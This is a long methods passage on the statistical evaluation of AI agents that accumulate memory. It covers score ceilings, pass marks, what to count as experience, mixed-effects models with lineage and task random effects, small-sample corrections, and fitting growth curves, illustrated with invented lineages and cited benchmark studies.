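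Dong and colleagues also found that forgetting generally increased with $t$. Some of that increase may be luck, because forgetting is calculated using the best score so far. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of solving each task at every attempt, whatever its memory holds. With two tests per task, at least one succeeds 91 percent of the time, so measured forgetting is 21 points. With five tests, it is 30 points. Real models are less random, since they tend to get the same tasks right each time, but Dong and colleagues did sample answers with some randomness. An evaluator can measure how much forgetting comes from luck by testing one saved memory several times on the same tasks.

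### Ceilings and pass marks

Even a held-out score can make a growth curve bend, because the score can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. Suppose experience triples a lineage's odds of solving any given task between one checkpoint and the next. Odds of 3 mean three successes for every failure. The table shows the lineage's expected scores on an easier and a harder test.

| Checkpoint | Easier test | Harder test |
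|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 96% | 25% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

The lineage's odds of success improve by the same factor throughout. In percentages, though, it seems to have levelled off by checkpoint 4 on the easier test and to be learning faster and faster on the harder one. Analysing the odds instead removes this distortion in principle, but a test on which every copy scores 0 or 100 percent can't show any change.

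Test designers try to avoid scores near the bottom or top of the scale. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that no current agent could complete in full. Singh and colleagues ran two chess settings for the same reason. A study with only the harder setting could have missed much of Claude Opus 4.8's progress. When an evaluator can't predict how good the agents will become, a test that mixes easy and hard tasks is safer.

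Pass marks have the opposite effect to cumulative averages and make gradual improvement look sudden. In the gravitational-wave run, the best score rose from 42.8 to 59.7 in about the first five hours. With a pass mark of 60, the agent would have failed throughout those five hours and then seemed to acquire the skill all at once. With a pass mark of 70, it would seem to have learned nothing in 12 hours.

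Many tasks have a built-in pass mark because every step has to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a ten-step task 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it completes the task 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 90 percent of the time. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' board games, a game that the agent doesn't finish within its budget of model calls counts as a loss, so an agent that learned to play better but more slowly could see its score fall. Recording partial credit alongside the pass rate lets an evaluator check whether a jump in the pass rate reflects a jump in skill.

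### What to count as experience

Evaluators can measure experience in tasks, hours, tokens, cost or the size of the memory. If every task uses the same number of tokens, switching from tasks to tokens only rescales the axis. But agents that read their notes before each task often use more tokens as the notes grow, and then the switch changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the four invented lineages use 100,000 tokens per task up to task 40 and 200,000 after that. They gain 8 points between tasks 20 and 40 and 6 points between tasks 40 and 80, so their gain per task falls by a factor of 2.7 and their gain per token falls by a factor of 5.3.

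The choice can also change which agent looks best. Singh and colleagues plotted held-out scores in chess, Go and Hex against the cost of learning. That cost includes the training games and the reviews between checkpoints, but not the tests. They fitted a curve for each model, found the cost at which the curve had completed 90 percent of its rise, and divided the gain by that cost.

| Model | Points gained per $1,000 of learning |
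|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |

Fable 5 reached the highest score after the same number of checkpoints, but Sol gained about five times as many points per dollar. (A rate of 298 points per $1,000 is about 3 points for every $10, and no model gained more than 100 points.) An operator with a fixed budget might prefer Sol, while one who needs the strongest player and can afford the training would choose Fable 5. The per-dollar rates depend on the providers' prices, so a price cut would raise a model's rate even if it learned no faster.

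Token counts don't depend on prices, but they can differ greatly between memory methods. Dong and colleagues found that a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a page of advice for every task, used about 36 times as many tokens as the same model without memory. It performed about as well as methods that used far fewer tokens. After both agents complete the same 100 tasks, the one with the cheatsheet has far more experience if experience is measured in tokens.

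Hours are the natural measure for a deployment that runs continuously, but they include time in which the agent does nothing useful. GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5 on EdgeBench, especially after the sixth hour, so it did less work in its 12 hours. Zhu and colleagues keep the interruptions in their results because real deployments have them too. That is reasonable for evaluating the service users get, but it makes it harder to tell how fast the model learns. Some environments also change on their own schedule, such as when data refreshes once a day, and an agent may then learn more from waiting overnight than from hours of extra work.

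Memory size is the least suitable measure of experience for most claims, because it depends on how the method manages its notes as well as on how much the agent has done. In the long software test, Wang and colleagues limited the memory to 384 records. Once that memory is full, its size stays the same while its contents keep changing. Methods that merge duplicates can shrink a memory as the agent works. Size is useful, however, for studying how much memory an agent should keep.

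Tasks are a sensible default measure of experience for most claims about long use, because an operator can usually estimate how many tasks an agent will do in a month. Tokens or cost are better when tasks vary a lot in length. Evaluators can log tasks, hours, tokens and cost at every checkpoint with little effort, which lets them redraw the curve against any of these later.

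## Mixed-effects models of checkpoint scores

The test results form a list of attempts. Each entry gives the lineage, the held-out task, the checkpoint and whether the attempt succeeded. The running example has 1,000 entries, because four lineages each tried the same 50 tasks at five checkpoints. Attempts by the same lineage, or at the same task, tend to have similar results. A mixed-effects model accounts for this similarity, so its growth curve has a realistic margin of error.

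### Building the model one term at a time

When each attempt ends in success or failure, the usual starting point is logistic regression. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. Let $p_k$ be the probability of success at checkpoint $k$, and let $x_k = \log_2(1 + n_k)$, where $n_k$ is the number of tasks the lineage has completed. Then

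$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_k.$$

Adding 1 to $n_k$ puts the empty-memory checkpoint at $x = 0$. After that, each doubling of experience raises $x$ by about 1. For the invented data the best fit is $\beta_0 = -1.44$ and $\beta_1 = 0.26$, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3. The fitted scores are 19, 37, 43, 49 and 55 percent, close to the observed 20, 35, 42, 50 and 56 percent, though other data may need a different curve.

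This regression gives a standard error of 0.034, which would put the slope nearly eight standard errors above zero. That standard error assumes the 1,000 attempts were independent, but the 250 attempts by lineage 1 all drew on one growing set of notes, and a bad early lesson could have affected most of them.

A random intercept gives each lineage $j$ its own deviation $a_j$ from the average, which raises or lowers its whole line. The regression assumes that the four deviations come from a common normal distribution and estimates its variance, so the results can also apply to lineages that nobody has run. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same method in defence testing, where a system performs better on some days than others and testers want conclusions that hold beyond the few days they observed.

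A random intercept alone is poorly suited to agents with memory. Lineages that start from the same model with empty memories are identical at checkpoint 0, so their first scores differ only by chance. Real differences appear later, as their notes diverge. A random slope models these differences by giving each lineage its own rate of improvement, $\beta_1 + b_j$. The random intercept still matters if the lineages start with different notes or do some work before the first test.

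The model also needs a term for each task, because some tasks are much harder than others. In three runs without memory, Ye and colleagues' agent solved 43.3 percent of the WebArena tasks every time and never solved 34.6 percent. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with the same average success rate, 54.8 percent, would have solved about 16 percent every time and never solved about 9 percent. The random effect $t_i$ captures these differences in difficulty.

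The last term, $c_{ik}$, covers a task that is unusually easy or hard at one checkpoint for every lineage. For example, a website might load slowly on the day of the 40-task test. Adding tasks reduces this source of error, but adding lineages doesn't, because all lineages face the same tasks.

With all the terms in place, the outcome $y_{ijk}$ of lineage $j$'s attempt at task $i$ at checkpoint $k$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) follows

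$$y_{ijk} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_{ijk}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \beta_0 + a_j + (\beta_1 + b_j)\,x_k + t_i + c_{ik}.$$

The fixed effects $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe a typical lineage on a typical task. Each random effect has mean zero and its own variance.

| Variance | What it measures | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_a^2$ | Differences between lineages at the start | The lineages did not start out equal |
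| $\sigma_b^2$ | Differences in how fast lineages improve | The next lineage may grow much faster or slower than the last |
| $\sigma_t^2$ | Differences in difficulty between tasks | Agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly never solve others |
| $\sigma_c^2$ | Task-specific changes at single checkpoints | Something besides general growth moved the scores |

The regression also estimates the correlation between $a_j$ and $b_j$, which is negative if weak starters tend to catch up. Luck remains even when all the effects are known, because an agent with a 50 percent chance of success still sometimes fails. On the log-odds scale this luck has a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3.

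Two more random effects are sometimes worth adding. One is for each combination of lineage and checkpoint. All 50 tests of a lineage at one checkpoint use the same saved memory, so a single bad update can lower every score, as happened to Claude Opus 5 at its last checkpoint in Go. The other is for each combination of lineage and task, because a lineage may have stored a method that makes it unusually good at one task.

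An evaluator can't always separate these effects from luck. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) similarly couldn't tell an agent's special aptitude for a task from a lucky attempt when they analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, because few agents had tried the same task twice under the same conditions. Testing each saved memory two or three times on every task would let an evaluator separate the effects from luck.

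The scale of the analysis also affects how large a variance looks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges classified 141 items from a safety test, 94 percent of which were rated safe. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44 percent of the variance on the percentage scale and 87 percent on the log-odds scale. It is therefore safer to convert a lineage effect back to percentage points before calling it large or small.

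### Two hundred attempts that are worth 58

The error from ignoring lineages depends on how similar the attempts within a lineage are. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this similarity as the share of total variance that lies between lineages. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05 at the 40-task checkpoint, where the invented lineages average 50 percent. The lineages' true scores would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so true scores of 40 and 60 percent would both be ordinary.

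If each lineage makes $m$ attempts, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45.$$

The 200 attempts therefore carry as much information as 58 independent ones, and the standard error grows from 3.5 to 6.6 points. This calculation ignores variation between tasks. The attempts are repeated measurements of four lineages, and biologists call the mistake of treating them as independent *pseudo-replication*.

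Adding more attempts reduces the standard error less than one might expect. The table shows the standard error at the same checkpoint for other test designs, still with $\rho = 0.05$.

| Lineages | Tasks per lineage | Standard error if lineages are ignored | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 25 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 50 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

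Using ten times as many tasks barely improves the estimate, but the naive standard error makes it look three times as precise. Messing found the same pattern in simulations of AI benchmarks. Standard errors that ignored choices such as prompt wording were 43 percent too small in his safety test and 57 percent too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding questions made the problem worse because it doesn't reduce the error from those choices. In the running example, the naive standard error is 46 percent too small.

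Hardy and colleagues worked out which kinds of extra testing help in practice. They analysed 30,859 attempts and split the variance in success among AI models, tasks and scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. For one benchmark, they express the reliability of a ranking of models as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}},$$

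where $n_i$ is the number of tasks and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. The variance $\sigma_M^2$ measures lasting differences between models. The others measure how far a model's advantage depends on the task ($\sigma_{IM}^2$), how far it depends on the scaffold ($\sigma_{MA}^2$), and what is left over ($\sigma_e^2$). A reliability of 1 would mean that new tasks and scaffolds never changed the ranking.

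Adding tasks does not remove the scaffold term from the denominator of the reliability coefficient. Each of the nine main benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures are on the log-odds scale and apply to the models that happened to be on the leaderboard, which may have been close in ability.

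The study doesn't cover lineages, but the same reasoning applies to them. An evaluator who compares two AI models after 80 tasks, with one lineage each, can't tell whether one model learns better or one lineage was lucky, no matter how many held-out tasks they use. Singh and colleagues' board-game results have the same limitation.

Extra lineages cost more than extra test tasks because each lineage has to do all the work between checkpoints. The price depends heavily on the agent. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for one run of GPT-5-mini through all 812 WebArena tasks and expected memory to add little to that cost. At that price, ten lineages would cost about as much as a few hours of a researcher's time.

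### When lineages grow at different rates

A random intercept corrects the standard error of a score but does little to correct the standard error of growth. If one lineage always scores 10 points higher than another, the gap cancels out when each lineage is compared with its own earlier score. The growth estimate becomes uncertain when lineages improve by different amounts, and only a random slope accounts for that variation.

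The invented scores are consistent with two very different accounts of the lineages. For simplicity, suppose each lineage solved 10 of the 50 tasks at the start.

| Lineage | Start | After 80 tasks, similar growth | After 80 tasks, diverging growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 20% | 52% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 44% | 24% |
| Average | 20% | 56% | 56% |

Pooling the attempts gives an average gain of 36 points with a standard error of 4.5 in both cases. A regression with a common slope would have a similar standard error, because it treats all differences in growth as the result of chance or of fixed gaps between lineages.

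We can now treat the four gains as the data. With similar growth, they are 48, 40, 32 and 24 points. Chance alone could produce that spread with 50 tasks per test. The average gain has a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95 percent interval from about 20 to 52. With diverging growth, the gains are 70, 50, 20 and 4 points, the standard error is 14.8, and the interval runs from −11 to 83. All four lineages improved, so an average decline is hard to believe, but the size of the typical gain is almost unknown.

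Omitting the random slope therefore overstates the evidence for growth, and using more tasks per test makes the overstatement worse. With 500 tasks per test, the common-slope regression would give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the gain, even though the lineages would diverge as much as before. Schielzeth and Forstmeier (2009), in *Conclusions beyond support*, warned of this overconfidence in studies of animal behaviour. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, made a similar argument about experiments on language, where researchers often included only random intercepts.

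### How much agents with memory differ

Ye and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on the size of these variances. They divided three benchmarks, WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA (which tests agents on customer-management software), into 12 groups of tasks. They ran each of two memory methods three times in the default task order, and compared the standard deviation of the three pass rates with that of the agent without memory. The standard deviation was larger with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and more than 50% larger in 11. On WebArena's map tasks, ReasoningBank raised it from 1.3 to 3.9 points.

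A single comparison of this kind is weak evidence because each standard deviation comes from three runs. Even if memory had no effect on the spread, the standard deviation with memory would be at least three times as large about 10 percent of the time. The count of 17 is better evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons independent, 17 or more rises would occur about 3 percent of the time. But both memory methods are compared with the same runs without memory, so the comparisons aren't independent and the true probability is higher.

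The evidence was weaker for other agents. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, the spread rose in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third memory method, in which a model edits a folder of notes and skills after each task, raised the spread in 10 of 16 comparisons on a test of office software. Memory probably increases the differences between runs for some agents, but not for all. Runs can differ widely with or without memory. In the office test, the gap between the best and worst of three runs of GPT-5.4-mini on one group of tasks was 9.8 points without memory and 13.4 with it.

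Ye and colleagues also increased the number of runs from three to six for one experiment and found that the gap between the best and worst run grew in most groups of tasks. Part of that growth comes from the extra runs alone, because the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws from a normal distribution is 1.7 standard deviations for three draws and 2.5 for six. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is the better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

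These pass rates come from the agents' work tasks, not held-out tests, so they can't be used directly in a model of checkpoint scores. But they suggest that an evaluator shouldn't estimate the variance between lineages from repeated runs of the stateless twin, since agents with memory may differ more from one another than those runs do.

### What three or four lineages can reveal

Estimating the variance between lineages precisely takes many lineages, and most studies of agents with memory have few. The table gives the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation between lineages, as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the lineages' scores are normally distributed.

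| Number of lineages | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If three lineages give a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points. A single lineage gives no estimate of the standard deviation.

The estimated variance between lineages can also be exactly zero, even when the lineages differ. Suppose the true intraclass correlation is 0.05 and each lineage does 50 tasks. By a standard approximation, the estimate will be zero about one time in six with four lineages, and nearly one time in four with three. The model then gives almost the same results as a regression that ignores lineage. An evaluator who sees a zero should suspect that the study is too small before concluding that the lineages are alike.

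One remedy is a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution over the values considered plausible beforehand. A common prior for the standard deviation between lineages is the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 1, measured in log-odds. A standard deviation of 1 is already large. If a typical lineage scores 50 percent, about two-thirds of lineages would score between 27 and 73 percent. The prior makes enormous differences unlikely, and averaging over all the plausible values keeps the estimate from being zero.

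With three or four lineages, though, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Hardy and colleagues use priors for the same reason, and they note that priors can produce estimates for poorly supported comparisons but can't make up for missing data. If changing the prior's scale from 0.5 to 2 changes the conclusion, the data are insufficient to settle the question.

Evaluators who prefer to avoid priors can use small-sample corrections. The simplest replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95 percent interval with the value from a $t$ distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of lineages minus one. The multiplier is then 3.18 for four lineages and 4.30 for three. For the 40-task score in the running example, the margin is 7 points ignoring lineages, 13 points with the design effect, and 21 points with both the design effect and the $t$ correction. For growth, a similar approach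 is to fit a separate slope for each lineage and analyse the slopes as ordinary numbers, as with the four gains above. This is somewhat less precise but rarely fails, whereas software for mixed-effects models often can't fit a random slope to so few lineages.

### HiBayES and a study of nine language models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has released software for Bayesian mixed-effects models of AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) explain that its main advantage is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also uses information from the other groups. Suppose one lineage solves 60 percent of its 50 tasks while the average across lineages is 50 percent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, partial pooling moves its estimate to about 57 percent. If the lineage had attempted only 10 tasks, the estimate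 would be about 53 percent, because a shorter test gives less information about that lineage.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the *HiBayES* paper reports three trials. The first tested one AI model on several benchmarks of different sizes, where conventional $t$-tests needed padded or trimmed data and could exaggerate effects. The second compared two AI models. The mixed-effects model and the $t$-tests gave similar differences, but the mixed-effects model gave a fuller account of the uncertainty. The third used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The agents solved many of these tasks either always or never, and a regression that allowed for extra variation in the success rate fitted the results better than one that didn't. None of the trials followed an agent as it accumulated memory.

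For conventional methods such as $t$-tests, Luettgau and colleagues recommend, as a rule of thumb, at least 20 to 30 data points per group. They expect mixed-effects models to give stable estimates with fewer because of partial pooling. But the running example already has 50 attempts per checkpoint for each of its four invented lineages. It needs more lineages, because an evaluator can't use partial pooling to learn how much a fifth would differ.

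The paper uses thresholds to show why the margin of error matters for safety. If a developer must act when a model scores above 25 percent on a dangerous task, the difference between 24.9 and 25.1 percent means almost nothing by itself, so the developer needs to know the probability that the true score is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 65 percent for the invented agent, whose lineages average 56 percent after 80 tasks. The probability that the true average is above 65 percent is roughly 0.5 percent if the analysis ignores lineages, and about 13 percent after the design effect and the $t$ correction.

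A second paper from 2025, *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, tests how well mixed-effects models work in very small studies. To find out whether language models do better in English than in Spanish, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) trained nine older, smaller models from three families to detect sexism in tweets, and tested each under six conditions (three tasks, each scored in two ways). A separate $t$-test for each condition would have only two degrees of freedom, too few to find even large effects, and six such tests would have about a 27 percent chance of at least one false positive. Benito-Santos and colleagues report that a mixed-effects model of all the results together could find significant differences between languages even with so few models.

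That is encouraging for evaluators with few lineages, but the example has the weakness described above. The formula for the single-language models gives each family and each model its own intercept but not its own slope. If the advantage of English differs between families, as the paper's plots suggest it may, the formula overstates the evidence for a general advantage. Three families are also too few to estimate how much families differ.

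### What the tasks stand for

The random effect for tasks raises the question of whether the evaluator wants to know how the agent does on these 50 tasks or on tasks like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They call performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all the questions that could have been in the set *generalized accuracy*. The estimates are about the same, but the margins of error differ because the one for generalized accuracy has to allow for the choice of questions.

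NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, illustrates the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy and about right for generalized accuracy. Two AI models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without firm evidence that they would differ on new ones. A mixed-effects model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check.

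Psychologists have known since the 1970s that ignoring variation between test items can lead to false conclusions. Benito-Santos and colleagues retell Herbert Clark's example of two researchers who test the same hypothesis with different samples of 20 words and reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, because each treats 20 words as if they were the whole language.

In a growth curve, the choice of tasks affects the gain less than the level. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint cancels most of the differences in difficulty, so an evaluator can measure the gain on these 50 tasks well even if the tasks are unusual. But the agent may not gain as much on other tasks. To estimate how much gains vary from task to task, the evaluator can also give each task its own random slope.

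NIST mainly recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It also suggests reporting the variance between questions separately from the variance within them. A group of AI models averaged about 83 percent on two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about tables and logic problems. Their results varied more between questions on the table problems and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logic problems. An evaluator could separate the variance in the same way at each checkpoint to see whether experience makes the results of an agent with memory more consistent.

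Keller and colleagues estimated these variances from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, and their data contain nothing that corresponds to a lineage. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses a similar mixed-effects approach to compare versions of Google's Gemini on 428 questions, with a random intercept for each question and for each of nine subtests. These studies cover the task part of the equation well, but an evaluator of agents with memory has to add the lineage terms.

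### The typical lineage and the average over lineages

The fixed effects $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe a typical lineage, one whose random effects are all zero. Its curve differs from the average of all the lineages' curves because the conversion from log-odds to percentages flattens near 0 and 100 percent. If the typical lineage scores 10 percent, lineages that happen to write worse notes can score at most 10 points lower, but those with better notes can score much higher, so the average is above 10 percent.

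The table shows how large the difference can be if the lineages' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 at every checkpoint. The table omits differences between tasks, which have a similar effect.

| Typical lineage | Average over all lineages |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 98% | 95% |

The average curve is flatter than the typical lineage's, rising from 17 to 83 percent while the typical lineage rises from 10 to 90. Someone who read the average curve as one agent's course would think that agents learn more gradually than they do. The difference nearly disappears when lineages vary less. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, a typical score of 10 percent corresponds to an average of about 10.6 percent.

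The average curve describes the total results of a company that runs thousands of copies of an agent, each with its own memory. The typical curve, with a range around it, is more useful to a person who uses one agent for a year. For a safety claim, the range may matter more than either curve. In the example above, when the typical lineage scores 10 percent on a dangerous task, about 7 percent of lineages score above 50 percent.

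## Growth curves and what produces their shapes

A mixed-effects model of checkpoint scores needs a formula for a typical lineage's curve. The straight line in log-odds was a convenient first choice, but evaluators can use several others. Two formulas can fit the same checkpoints about equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether the agent has nearly stopped improving.

### Five formulas

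In the table, $S(n)$ is the expected score after $n$ tasks and $S_0$ is the score with an empty memory. Where a curve has an asymptote, $A$ is the total rise, so the asymptote is $S_0 + A$.

| Curve | Formula for $S(n)$ | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $S_0 + A\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau})$ | $\tau$: tasks needed for 63 percent of the rise |
| Power | $S_0 + A\,[1 - (1 + n/c)^{-\alpha}]$ | $\alpha$: how fast the remaining gap closes; $c$: scale of experience |
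| Hyperbolic | $S_0 + A\,\dfrac{n}{n + h}$ | $h$: tasks needed for half the rise |
| Logarithmic | $S_0 + b\,\ln(1 + n/c)$ | $b$: points gained, divided by 0.69, per doubling of experience; $c$: scale of experience |
| Log-sigmoid | $S_0 + \dfrac{A}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^s}$ | $n_{50}$: tasks needed for half the rise; $s$: steepness |

On an exponential curve, every task closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. With $\tau = 18$ that fraction is 5.4 percent, and half the total gain comes in the first 12 or 13 tasks. On a power curve the fraction shrinks as experience grows. Once $n$ is much larger than $c$, each doubling of experience multiplies the gap by $2^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the gap falls by 29 percent between tasks 100 and 200, and by another 29 percent between 200 and 400. A logarithmic curve has no asymptote and eventually passes 100 percent, so it can describe only a limited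 range of an agent's experience.

The other three curves are special or limiting cases of the power curve. With $\alpha = 1$, the power curve is the hyperbola. It approaches the exponential as $\alpha$ grows very large and $c$ grows in proportion, and the logarithm as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero and $A$ grows to compensate. Choosing among the four mostly means estimating $\alpha$, which is hard with only a few checkpoints.

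The log-sigmoid curve is a symmetrical S when plotted against the logarithm of experience. Experience must grow by a factor of $81^{1/s}$ for the curve to go from 10 to 90 percent of its rise, which is a factor of 81 for $s = 1$ and 9 for $s = 2$. When $s = 1$, the curve is the hyperbola. Plotted against experience itself, the curve starts slowly only if $s$ is greater than 1.

### Where the log-sigmoid curve turns up

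Pharmacologists know the log-sigmoid as the Hill curve, which relates the dose of a drug to its effect. It is also what a logistic regression on the logarithm of experience produces. If

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_2 n,$$

then solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^s}, \qquad n_{50} = 2^{-\beta_0/\beta_1}, \qquad s = \frac{\beta_1}{\ln 2}.$$

This is a log-sigmoid curve that starts at zero and has a fixed ceiling of 100 percent. The regression for the running example used $1 + n$ in place of $n$, which lets the curve start at 19 percent. The curve reaches 50 percent after about 45 tasks.

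An agent may never solve some tasks, whatever notes it keeps, and a regression with a fixed ceiling cannot represent that. It can account for slowing growth only by making the curve very shallow. In the running example $s$ is 0.38, and at that steepness the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes roughly a 100,000-fold increase in experience. A curve with a free ceiling can describe the same scores as an ordinary rise towards a lower limit, but it requires estimating one more parameter.

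The best-so-far scores in *EdgeBench* follow the formula

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^\beta},$$

where $t$ is hours of work. The fitted curve starts at zero, which suits an agent that has produced nothing yet. Singh and colleagues plotted held-out game scores against the cost of learning, $C$, and used

$$\hat S(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $C^h$ gives $A/(1 + (C_{50}/C)^h)$, so the two formulas differ only in the starting score, $S_0$, which is included because an agent with an empty folder can already win some games.

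Singh and colleagues estimated all four parameters together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed game results most probable. The fitted curve can only rise, and they note that it captures the overall gain but smooths over setbacks. Claude Opus 4.8 improved substantially in Hex but got worse at Go, so its combined curve, which averages chess, Go and Hex, doesn't describe its performance in either game.

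### Three curves through the same five checkpoints

Each of the following formulas fits the invented lineages well:

$$20 + 35\,(1 - e^{-n/18}), \qquad 20 + \frac{45\,n}{n + 20}, \qquad 20 + 11.82\,\ln(1 + n/4).$$

| Experience (tasks) | Observed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 34.9% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 42% | 43.5% | 42.5% | 41.2% |
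| 40 | 50% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| 80 | 56% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

The curves never differ by more than 2.9 points at a checkpoint. The standard error of a score near 50 percent is 3.5 points if the 200 attempts are independent, and 6.6 points if we allow for differences between lineages as before. The hyperbola fits the observed scores best, but that could easily be chance. Yet after 80 tasks the exponential rises almost no further, the hyperbola can rise another 9 points, and the logarithm rises without limit.

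Researchers often judge a fitted curve by $R^2$, which compares its squared errors with those of a flat line at the average score. A perfect fit has an $R^2$ of 1. Here the exponential gets 0.993, the logarithm 0.996 and the hyperbola 0.9997. All three look excellent because a flat line describes scores that rise by 36 points so poorly. Even a straight line against the number of tasks, which ignores the slowing, gets 0.80.

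Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested how well $R^2$ identifies the correct curve by simulating data from known curves of the kind pharmacologists use. They compared it with Akaike weights, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. In some cases the Akaike weights favoured the true curve over a rival by a factor of up to 500, while $R^2$ differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. Adjusted $R^2$, which is meant to correct for extra parameters, still strongly favoured the more complicated curves. *A Critical Review of Data Science Applications in Resource Recovery* explains that for nonlinear curves, $R^2$ is no longer the share of variance explained and can be negative.

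Even a better measure can't distinguish the two curves if the data contain too little information. The invented scores support the hyperbola only about 1.2 times as strongly as the exponential, according to an Akaike calculation that treats the attempts as independent.

### How the mix of tasks shapes the curve

One explanation for the shape of growth curves has little to do with the agent. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, starts from the kinds of situation that a learner meets. Suppose every task belongs to one of $K$ kinds, and that a task is of kind $k$ with probability $p_k$. The agent masters a kind the first time it meets it and never forgets it. The probability that it hasn't met kind $k$ in $t$ tasks is $(1 - p_k)^t$, and the next task is of that kind with probability $p_k$. Adding up over all the kinds gives the probability that the next task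 is a familiar one:

$$L(t) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k (1 - p_k)^t.$$

If all the kinds are equally likely, each $p_k$ is $1/K$ and the formula becomes

$$L(t) = 1 - (1 - 1/K)^t \approx 1 - e^{-t/K},$$

an exponential curve. For example, an agent might solve 20 percent of unfamiliar tasks and 55 percent of familiar ones. With 18 equally likely kinds of task, its expected score would follow almost exactly the exponential curve fitted to the invented data.

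Real work usually has a few common kinds of task and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1. After $t$ tasks the agent has probably met the kinds with probability above $1/t$, roughly the $t^{1/a}$ most common. The combined probability of the rarer kinds is proportional to $t^{-(1 - 1/a)}$, so the share of unfamiliar tasks shrinks along a power curve. Novikov derives the same exponent by replacing the sum with an integral. The table gives the share of unfamiliar tasks for 20 equally likely kinds and for a heavy-tailed mix with $a = 2$.

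| Tasks completed | Unfamiliar, equally likely kinds | Unfamiliar, heavy-tailed mix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 15% |
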